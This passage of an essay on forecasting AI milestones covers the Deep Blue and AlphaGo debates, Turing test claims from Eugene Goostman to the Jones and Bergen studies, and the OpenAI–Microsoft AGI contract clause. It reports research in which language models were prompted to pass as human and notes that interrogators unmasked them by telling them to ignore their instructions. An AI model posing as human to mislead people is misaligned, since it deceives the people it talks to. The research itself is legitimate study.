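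### Hofstadter before and after

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He thought some programs might be able to beat anyone, but that they would have general intelligence rather than play only chess, and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

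Douglas Hofstadter's best-known comment on Deep Blue is from a February 1996 report, after Kasparov had lost a game but won the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He thought Deep Blue had bypassed deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had treated chess as a creative activity comparable to music and literature, but he now ranked chess below them because he thought they required a soul. In 2007 he said that he would not have predicted the champion's defeat by such a boring kind of program, and that the program had no intelligence.

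McDermott also compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. In Hofstadter's version, flying stands for playing chess well and flapping for thinking, so a machine can play well without thinking. McDermott instead uses flying to stand for thinking and flapping for the human way of doing it. They agree about how Deep Blue works, and another match would not have reduced their disagreement.

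Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis defended part of Hofstadter's view in his *Retrospective Review of Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that events had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction. Deep Blue could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" But he thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that the essential point would stand even if a later program won. That may well be true, but it means Kasparov's victory was not much evidence for the point.

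### Go

After chess, attention moved to Go, in which players place stones on a board to surround territory. Go has far too many possible continuations for Deep Blue's method to work. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told a New York Times writer that a computer might take a hundred years or longer to beat humans at the game. The writer said in the article that a win over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

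A frequently told story about later forecasts rests on weak evidence. *June 2012: 0/33 Turing Award winners predict computers…*, a post on LessWrong, describes a show of hands at a conference for Alan Turing's centenary, where one person in the audience expected computers to win at Go in under ten years. The 33 in the title is the number of prizewinners due to attend, and nobody counted their votes. Readers who watched the recording noticed that many people never raised a hand, and that "ten years" could have meant "within ten years" or "about ten years from now".

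The same discussion includes a better forecasting method, which is to extrapolate from the programs' rate of improvement. By 2012 the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs, and they had been improving for decades by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year. One commenter put the gap to the world's best players at less than five stones. At that rate, it would close in about five years, around 2017. This calculation was made after the event, but the ratings were available in 2012.

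DeepMind's AlphaGo reached this milestone slightly sooner. It searched through possible continuations, guided by neural networks that its developers had trained on millions of human moves and then on games against itself. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reports that it won all five games against the European champion, Fan Hui, and that earlier programs had played only at amateur level. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected such a win within the next decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

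The New York Times writer then returned to the subject in a piece that also ran in Deccan Herald as *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*. Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly". The writer said his own claim about what a win would mean "doesn't seem so true anymore". He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples, while people seem to need only a few.

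### The AI effect, or learning

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted this in *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950). He wrote that because people generally believed skilful chess required thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their concept of it. Simon accepted that thinking could be mechanised, while Hofstadter narrowed his concept of it.

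In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that once AI solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, which leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observed in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works. AlphaGo fits McCorduck's account better than Brooks's, because people discounted its win even though its networks are much harder to understand than Deep Blue's search.

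The usual explanation of the AI effect is that people want to keep a special place for humans. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes this view to Hofstadter, whose own remarks about music and the soul are among the best examples of it.

The alternative is that people learned something about chess. Before Deep Blue, the only strong chess players they knew were human beings, who could also hold a conversation and learn a trade, so it was reasonable to guess that these abilities came together. That guess justified using chess as a proxy test for general intelligence. Then a machine played better than any human but could not say what checkmate was. Continuing to treat chess as a sign of general ability after that would have meant ignoring the evidence.

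I find this explanation convincing for objections like McDermott's and Mitchell's, which point to things the machine demonstrably could not do. If a later machine could do them, the objections would lapse. The explanation doesn't work for the complaint that Deep Blue was only searching blindly, because people could say the same of any computer, however capable. Searle's appeal to consciousness also applies to every computer, but he had argued against mechanical thought before Deep Blue won anything, so he wasn't changing his standard in response to its success. Critics of the Turing test likewise raised many of their objections long before anyone claimed a machine had passed it.

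Chess should have made people more careful about Go. In 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking in The Spokesman-Review what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and he suggested Go. Yet the New York Times writer made his claim about Go just after Deep Blue, a narrow program, had won at a game that people thought required general intelligence.

A failed forecast still counts as a failure even if people learn from it. Hofstadter was probably right in 1996 that chess does not require general intelligence, which is why his 1979 prediction was wrong.

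## The Turing test: its predictions and the claims that it was passed

The Turing test checks whether a machine can hold a typed conversation so well that people cannot tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a clearer one. He decided against answering the original question by studying how people normally use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to taking a Gallup poll.

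He proposed a game instead. An interrogator communicates only in writing with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. Most later researchers have simply asked interrogators to tell a person from a machine.

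### Turing's two forecasts

Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Either forecast could come true without the other, because the first is about a machine's performance in a test and the second is about what educated people will say.

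Turing was right about the hardware. He measured capacity in bits, so his figure of 10⁹ is 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he describes in the paper. By 2000, an ordinary home computer could store far more than 125 megabytes.

But nobody seems to have written a program that played the game that well by then. The best evidence is the Loebner Prize, an annual contest founded by the American businessman Hugh Loebner and first held in 1991. Judges exchanged messages with people and programs, and the most humanlike program won a bronze medal. Loebner reserved larger prizes for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and nobody ever won them. A Metaculus question on AGI still refers to one of these, the silver medal. David Levy, who had won the bet about computer chess, led the team that took the bronze in 1997.

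At the first contest, five of the ten judges took the winning program, PC Therapist, for a human. That share exceeded Turing's figure nine years early, but the organisers had limited each conversation to a single topic, while Turing's interrogator could ask about almost anything. The topic for PC Therapist was "whimsical conversation", so a silly answer to a serious question was acceptable.

The second forecast was also wrong for 2000. When Simon said in 1996 that Deep Blue was thinking, John Searle contradicted him. In 2014, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* followed the news of a supposed pass with the question "But can it really think?" Anyone who says in 2026 that machines think should still expect an argument. Few people who say a slow computer is "thinking" mean it as a claim about the machine's mind, though a generous reader could count this long-accepted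 usage in Turing's favor, because he mentioned "the use of words" as well as educated opinion. A poll would be a sensible way to score this forecast, even though Turing thought it an absurd way to find out whether machines think.

### The 30 percent "pass mark"

If interrogators are right 70 percent of the time, they are wrong 30 percent of the time, and people often treat that 30 percent as the score a machine needs to pass. An account in Communications of the ACM, for example, refers to "Turing's 30% criterion". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* that Turing was predicting how well machines would do by 2000, and never made the figure a condition for passing.

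Turing's own standard was how often the man fools the interrogator in the game between a man and a woman. If men do so in 40 percent of games, for example, a machine has to as well. Turing didn't say how often men succeed, so he can't have meant 30 percent as the standard. Researchers now generally use 50 percent, the rate at which interrogators pick the machine as often as the person. At 30 percent, they pick the person more than twice as often as the machine.

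The 50 percent standard makes sense only in the three-person test, where the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and must say which is the human. In the two-person test, the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is human. Suppose interrogators in a two-person test call real people human 80 percent of the time and a machine human 60 percent of the time. The machine fools them more often than not, but the gap between the two scores shows that they can still tell it apart from people to some extent. The three-person test includes this comparison automatically, because an interrogator who picks the machine must also reject a real person.

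The three-person test is also usually harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare it with a real person instead of relying on a general idea of how people talk, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

### Eugene Goostman

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced, in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a program named Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass the test. The university had organised a contest at the Royal Society in London over the previous two days. According to The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight*, 30 judges talked to 5 chatbots and 25 people. Goostman fooled 10 of the 30 judges, or 33 percent, in five-minute conversations. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 percent. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the event, puts the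 program's earlier scores at 25 percent in 2008 and 29 percent in 2012.

Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports that critics complained this persona disguised odd replies. A judge who would have been suspicious of poor English or ignorance in an adult could attribute them to the boy's age and nationality. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges* presents the result as a significant insight into machine conversation, but it attributes the judges' mistakes to quirky, light-hearted answers and humanlike errors, which tends to support the critics.

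Warwick and Shah, in *Can machines think?*, describe an interrogator comparing a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time. Some accounts of the contest make it sound like a two-person test, but Warwick and Shah are the better source because Kevin Warwick was one of the organisers. They count an interrogator as fooled if he or she "could not say for certain" which was which. If the contest used the same rule, a judge who was merely unsure would have counted in Goostman's favour.

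Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, was among the experts who disputed the claim, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Aaronson thought the misuse of the 30 percent figure mattered less than the quality of the conversation. No chatbot of 2014 could reliably keep up an exchange like one of Turing's sample dialogues, in which an interrogator asks a witness about a line in its sonnet. The witness says nobody would want to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

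At most, Goostman's result would show that Turing's first forecast came true fourteen years late. Even that is doubtful, because the sample was small, with ten of thirty judges fooled.

### The Jones and Bergen experiments

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since run much better experiments at the University of California San Diego, beginning with two-person tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried many instructions for GPT-4 in a public online game. Interrogators took the most successful version for a human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a controlled five-minute experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent. They called this the first robust demonstration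 that a machine had passed a two-player test, but the 13-point gap suggests that interrogators could still tell the difference to some extent.

They then ran their first three-person studies, releasing the results in 2025 and publishing them in a journal in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and chose which witness was human after at most five minutes. The median game contained only eight messages.

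The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona version also told it to behave like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the AI as the human.

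| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is the strongest because interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the person. Interrogators who weren't trying would pick each witness about half the time, so lack of effort could explain a failure to find a difference, but not this result. The interrogators in the experiment also usually spotted ELIZA, so it could detect a weak machine.

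The evidence for LLaMa, a model from Meta, is weaker. Students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of 50 percent, but also with one as low as about 36 percent, which would mean the students could often tell the model from the human.

ELIZA's scores also show that Goostman's 33 percent means little. Participants recruited through Prolific took ELIZA for the human in 27 percent of games. A program with that success rate would fool at least ten of thirty judges about 29 percent of the time by chance. With five such programs competing, the chance that at least one would do so is higher still.

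Turing's first forecast had therefore come true by 2025 at the latest, about 25 years after his date. Fulfilling it took far more storage than he expected. The 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B, at the usual 16 bits each, take up about 6,500 times the capacity he had in mind.

### The persona, and what interrogators asked

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human 36 percent of the time, down from 73 percent, and neither it nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out how to do so. Jones and Bergen still count the result with the persona as a pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model.

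That is a reasonable reply if the question is what the machine can do when someone sets it up well. But the persona might seem to give GPT-4.5 the same advantage that being a foreign child gave Goostman. Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks cannot explain a win, because the model has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. This comparison makes their test much harder than Goostman's, especially when students were judging, because the human witnesses were fellow students who could talk about campus life. However, nobody told the human witnesses to play a character, and Jones and Bergen concede that people given the same instructions might have done as well as the model.

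Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard way to bypass a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked poorly, perhaps because the models' training data includes so much writing about such experiences.

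Interrogators were also more often right when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Turing foresaw a little of this in his sample questions, where a witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100. But he probably didn't expect machines to know so much that ignorance would become one of the better signs of a human.

### Longer and harder tests

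Because five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants, in which every game lasted the full fifteen minutes and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. GPT-5's lead over real people was only marginally significant. It did worse than GPT-4.5, but there is no way to tell whether this was because of the extra time or the change of model.

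Jones and Bergen have not tested expert interrogators, interrogators with money at stake, or conversations of an hour or more. Their evidence on whether expertise would help is mixed. In 2023, people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. In the three-person studies, knowledge about the models made no consistent difference. But these participants were students and online workers, and few would have had the skills of a professional AI tester.

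Other researchers have changed the format. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a test in which several people and several AI systems take part. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and guessing where a person would look. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and describe the gap between people and AI as narrowing. These tests cover more of human behaviour than Jones and Bergen's, but they do not show how a conversation lasting hours would go.

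### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A bet from 2002 does specify hours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) has a stake of $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), provide for three judges, three human participants and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four for two hours by text message, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The humans and the computer may all invent life stories. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

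- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four participants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans.

For example, a computer ranked 2, 3 and 3 has a median rank of 3, so it meets the second condition if two of the humans have medians of 3 or lower. The ranking makes it harder for a computer to win just because the judges are trusting. If they call everyone human, the computer meets the first condition but can still fail the second by ranking last.

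These rules are much more detailed than Turing's, but they leave some questions open. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third chooses the judges, but the rules don't specify whether the judges should be experts. A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Kurzweil and Kapor can also agree to change the rules if they prove unfair or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. If a computer wins one trial and loses two in 2029, the result may depend on how the three committee members interpret the 2002 rules.

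The bet was still open in April 2026, when its page showed no winner. Kurzweil did not claim victory after the Goostman contest. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he still expected a pass in 2029 and didn't think a fifteen-minute test was long enough. He attributed that length to Turing, but Turing wrote of five minutes.

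Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle the bet, because each interview in the bet lasts eight times as long as their longest games and the judge can give one participant full attention. A good judge could spend the first hour trying the strange remarks and tricks that worked best in their study, and spend the second following up.

### Objections that came before the result

Many people now say that the test doesn't measure intelligence. If they began saying so only because a machine had passed, this would be another example of the AI effect. One way to check is to look for the same objection in work published before any machine was close to passing.

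In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined that he was locked in a room with a book of rules in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's. He would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word of it. A computer also only follows rules, so he concluded that passing would not show that it understands anything. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review comparing brains with artificial neural networks, restates the point that the test involves observing behaviour and does not measure understanding.

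In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in a machine. After each message from the interrogator, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers.

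Nobody could build Block's machine. If English carries about one bit of information per character, there are about 10⁹⁰ sensible messages of 300 characters, the limit in Jones and Bergen's game, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. His example still shows that good conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence. But GPT-4.5 is far too small to work by looking up stored conversations, so the example doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

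In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize encouraged tricks such as PC Therapist's whimsy instead of progress towards intelligence. His criticism applies almost unchanged to Goostman's persona, but less well to Jones and Bergen's studies, because he objected mainly to the restricted contest and their interrogators could raise any subject.

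Someone who relies on Searle's or Block's argument in 2026 is therefore using a standard more than forty years old. But Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the Turing test, so a critic who ignored them all until 2025 could still find a precedent for almost any reason to dismiss a pass. Some people had also committed themselves to the test. Under the rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, a computer that judges cannot reliably unmask "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". Anyone who agreed with that in 2002, and would dismiss a pass under the same rules in 2029, would have changed their standard, even though Searle had published his objection in 1980.

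The check works better for individual critics than for the whole field. One can look at what a critic said about the test beforehand, and especially whether they cited machines' failures as evidence that the machines were not intelligent. A critic who did so but now says that passing means nothing should explain the change.

Critics also differ in whether they deny that the machine passed or deny that passing shows intelligence. Searle and Block assumed a machine that passes, so their arguments support only the second denial. Some responses since 2025 are closer to the first. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wanted stricter conditions before anyone called the result a pass. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) accepts that models pass the traditional forms, but proposes a harder version in which, for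 example, the human witness could be an expert programmer. Proposing a harder test is fair if its supporters present it as a new one. Kurzweil can fairly reject a fifteen-minute pass because he agreed to two-hour interviews in 2002, but a critic who first asked for two hours after seeing the 2025 results does not have that justification.

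## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft included terms that would change once OpenAI achieved AGI. Far more money depended on that disputed milestone than on the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. The companies rewrote the terms more than once and dropped them in April 2026, when OpenAI had still not declared AGI. Some of this history is known from the companies' announcements or a lawsuit, and some only from press reports about documents the companies never released.

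### The 2019 contract

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Microsoft got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to provide its cloud computing. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which implied that the licence would not cover AGI.

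The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" and is hard to apply.

It therefore mattered who would apply it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. The article draws on press reports from July 2025, so it may not describe the 2019 terms exactly. If it does, Microsoft had no vote and would presumably have had to go to court to contest a declaration. But Microsoft had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had supplied 85 percent of the outside investors'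 money.

The case for giving the decision to the board was that it ran a nonprofit whose stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and that a licence ending at AGI would prevent one company from controlling the technology. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined this ending with the board paying investors the limited return it had promised them, saying "bye", and going back to work for humanity.

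The board would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its own organisation's claim. Suppose OpenAI had built a model that some experts called AGI and others didn't. If the board had sided with the first group, OpenAI could have taken the model away from Microsoft and sold it elsewhere. But that would have antagonised Microsoft, which provided most of OpenAI's money and computers. While OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, it probably had more to lose than to gain from a declaration. Once it could raise money and rent computers elsewhere, it could have more to gain, even if its models were no better.

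### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the largest of the three investments that Quartz (2026) lists. The companies didn't disclose the terms. In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that the 2023 agreement contained a new test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report.

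There was a maximum because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, though Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that she doubted the cap was "terribly constraining". At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed a January 2023 memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. The memo supports the size of the reported figure, but GeekWire describes it as a projection of Microsoft's return, so the link between that money and AGI still depends on The Information's report.

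If the press accounts of the board's authority and the profit threshold are both right, the board could declare AGI, but no longer on the basis of a model's performance alone. Microsoft could have disputed a declaration by arguing that the profit threshold had not been met.

Defining AGI by profit makes sense in an investment contract, because it lets investors keep their licence until the technology can repay them in full. It is a poor test of capability, because a profitable product can be unintelligent and because whether a system qualifies also depends on the competition it faces. If three companies built equally capable systems in the same month, each able to do most office jobs, competition could push prices down until none of them could make $100 billion. If only one company had built such a system, it might easily have reached that figure.

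The phrase "ability to generate" adds another difficulty because OpenAI would not have needed to earn the money first. Somebody would have had to forecast its profits, and the argument would then have been about future prices, costs and competitors rather than what the machine could do.

The threshold may also have been rising. A footnote in the 2023 memo provided for Microsoft's maximum return to increase by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. If the definition of AGI followed that maximum, a system that qualified in 2024 might have fallen well short in 2029.

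### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, which Microsoft had the power to veto. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September (Microsoft, 2025) and a full agreement in October. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in the new company, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

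OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The agreement also made the answer less important to Microsoft. Previously, as Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, explains, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI reached AGI. Now it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. According to the summary that OpenAI (2025) published, the following still depended on AGI:

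- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure its exclusive right to offer developers access to the models, "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".
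- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before AGI had been declared, limits on computing power would apply.

These terms refer to different dates. The revenue share would end when the panel verified AGI, and the limits on computing would end when OpenAI declared it. "Until AGI" could mean either date, or the date when the capability first existed. The full contract may be clearer than the summary. Otherwise, if OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had not confirmed it until November, the companies could have spent eight months arguing over whether Microsoft's rights were still exclusive.

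The panel was an improvement on having OpenAI's board judge its own claim, because the panel could reject a premature declaration. But it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not have checked whether OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. The summary describes no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process.

The companies also did not publish a test for the panel to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. It adds that Nadella and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not share a definition when they discussed AGI in a joint podcast. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder notes elsewhere. The panel resembles Metaculus' Resolution Council, except that Metaculus publishes the question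 its council has to answer. Experts whose definition of AGI left out physical work might have verified it years before experts whose definition included it, so billions of dollars for both companies depended on who sat on the panel.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own relationship had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). According to the statement, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI has achieved it were also unchanged. OpenAI could therefore still declare AGI, and the panel could still refuse to verify it.

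The statement did not give the definition, and it is hard to reconstruct. GeekWire reports that the October agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Without caps, a threshold equal to the maximum return would have been undefined unless the contract named a fixed sum. In April, a Financial Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), used the 2019 wording for the clause's definition. The contract may no longer have included the profit threshold by then, or the reporters may have used the best-known wording.

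### The end of the clause

The companies amended the contract again on 27 April 2026, two months after saying that nothing had changed. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It says that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, and that these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Field inferred from that phrase that the clause was no longer in force, and the Financial Times reported that the companies had scrapped it. Nobody now has to declare AGI under the contract, and there is no panel to contest a declaration.

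Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, so OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. It also stops paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20 percent. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its own sales, according to the Financial Times. The companies did not publish the cap on those payments, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* and GeekWire both relay a press report that it is $38 billion. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales.

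The companies said the change would simplify the partnership and make it more flexible and predictable. OpenAI added that it "removes the bottlenecks". The person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Microsoft no longer had to worry that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause.

By April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products were safe through 2032, whatever the panel decided. Several accounts of the amendment, including the Financial Times', say the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, which was true before October 2025 but no longer. Microsoft could still lose its revenue share, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods. It gave up the exclusive rights anyway, and OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, except what Microsoft needs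 to sell products.

Outsiders mostly attributed the new terms to the cloud business. The Decoder, citing The Information, says the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had considered legal action over the $50 billion Amazon deal. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, quotes one analyst who thought the new terms would help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers, and another who thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. Siegler, a technology writer, thought the limits on OpenAI's payments would help it attract investors when it went public, while Microsoft got to end its "AGI prenup".

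These explanations are compatible with the companies' own. The dispute over Amazon explains the timing better than a general wish for simplicity does, since the companies had reaffirmed the old terms only two months earlier. Once they were renegotiating, both had reason to replace an unpredictable ruling with a date and a sum of money. None of the explanations involves a discovery about how close OpenAI was to AGI.

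### Forecasting a declaration

If OpenAI sold $50 billion of products a year, Microsoft's share would be $10 billion. On 26 April 2026, OpenAI could have ended that obligation by declaring AGI and convincing the panel. Two days later, the same declaration about the same model would not have reduced the payments, a change that a forecaster who had studied only the models would have missed.

The amendment could make a declaration of AGI more or less likely, and it is hard to say which. OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI, and Field thinks the company may never have to announce that it has reached it. But OpenAI also no longer has to convince a panel or risk a legal fight with its largest shareholder, so its executives can use the word more freely. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) argues that AGI now matters almost only as part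 of the story the industry tells. If so, forecasters should consider what OpenAI wants to tell investors and customers as well as what its models can do.

The amendment is also not reliable evidence of what OpenAI privately expected. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft up to three years early if the panel verified AGI in 2027, which might suggest that its executives weren't sure this would happen. But in return it received a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell through Amazon, and even someone who expected AGI within a year could have found that exchange worthwhile.

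Because the companies abolished the panel, a January 2026 forecast that it would verify AGI by 2030 can no longer come true, even if OpenAI builds a system that everyone accepts as AGI. A question writer could have guarded against this by stating how the question would resolve in that case.

OpenAI's next big target may cause similar trouble. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and The Decoder reports that they intend to "define what that means" at that point. Anyone forecasting whether OpenAI will announce success by then therefore also has to predict which definition it will choose.

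## Prediction questions on AGI and the rules that resolve them

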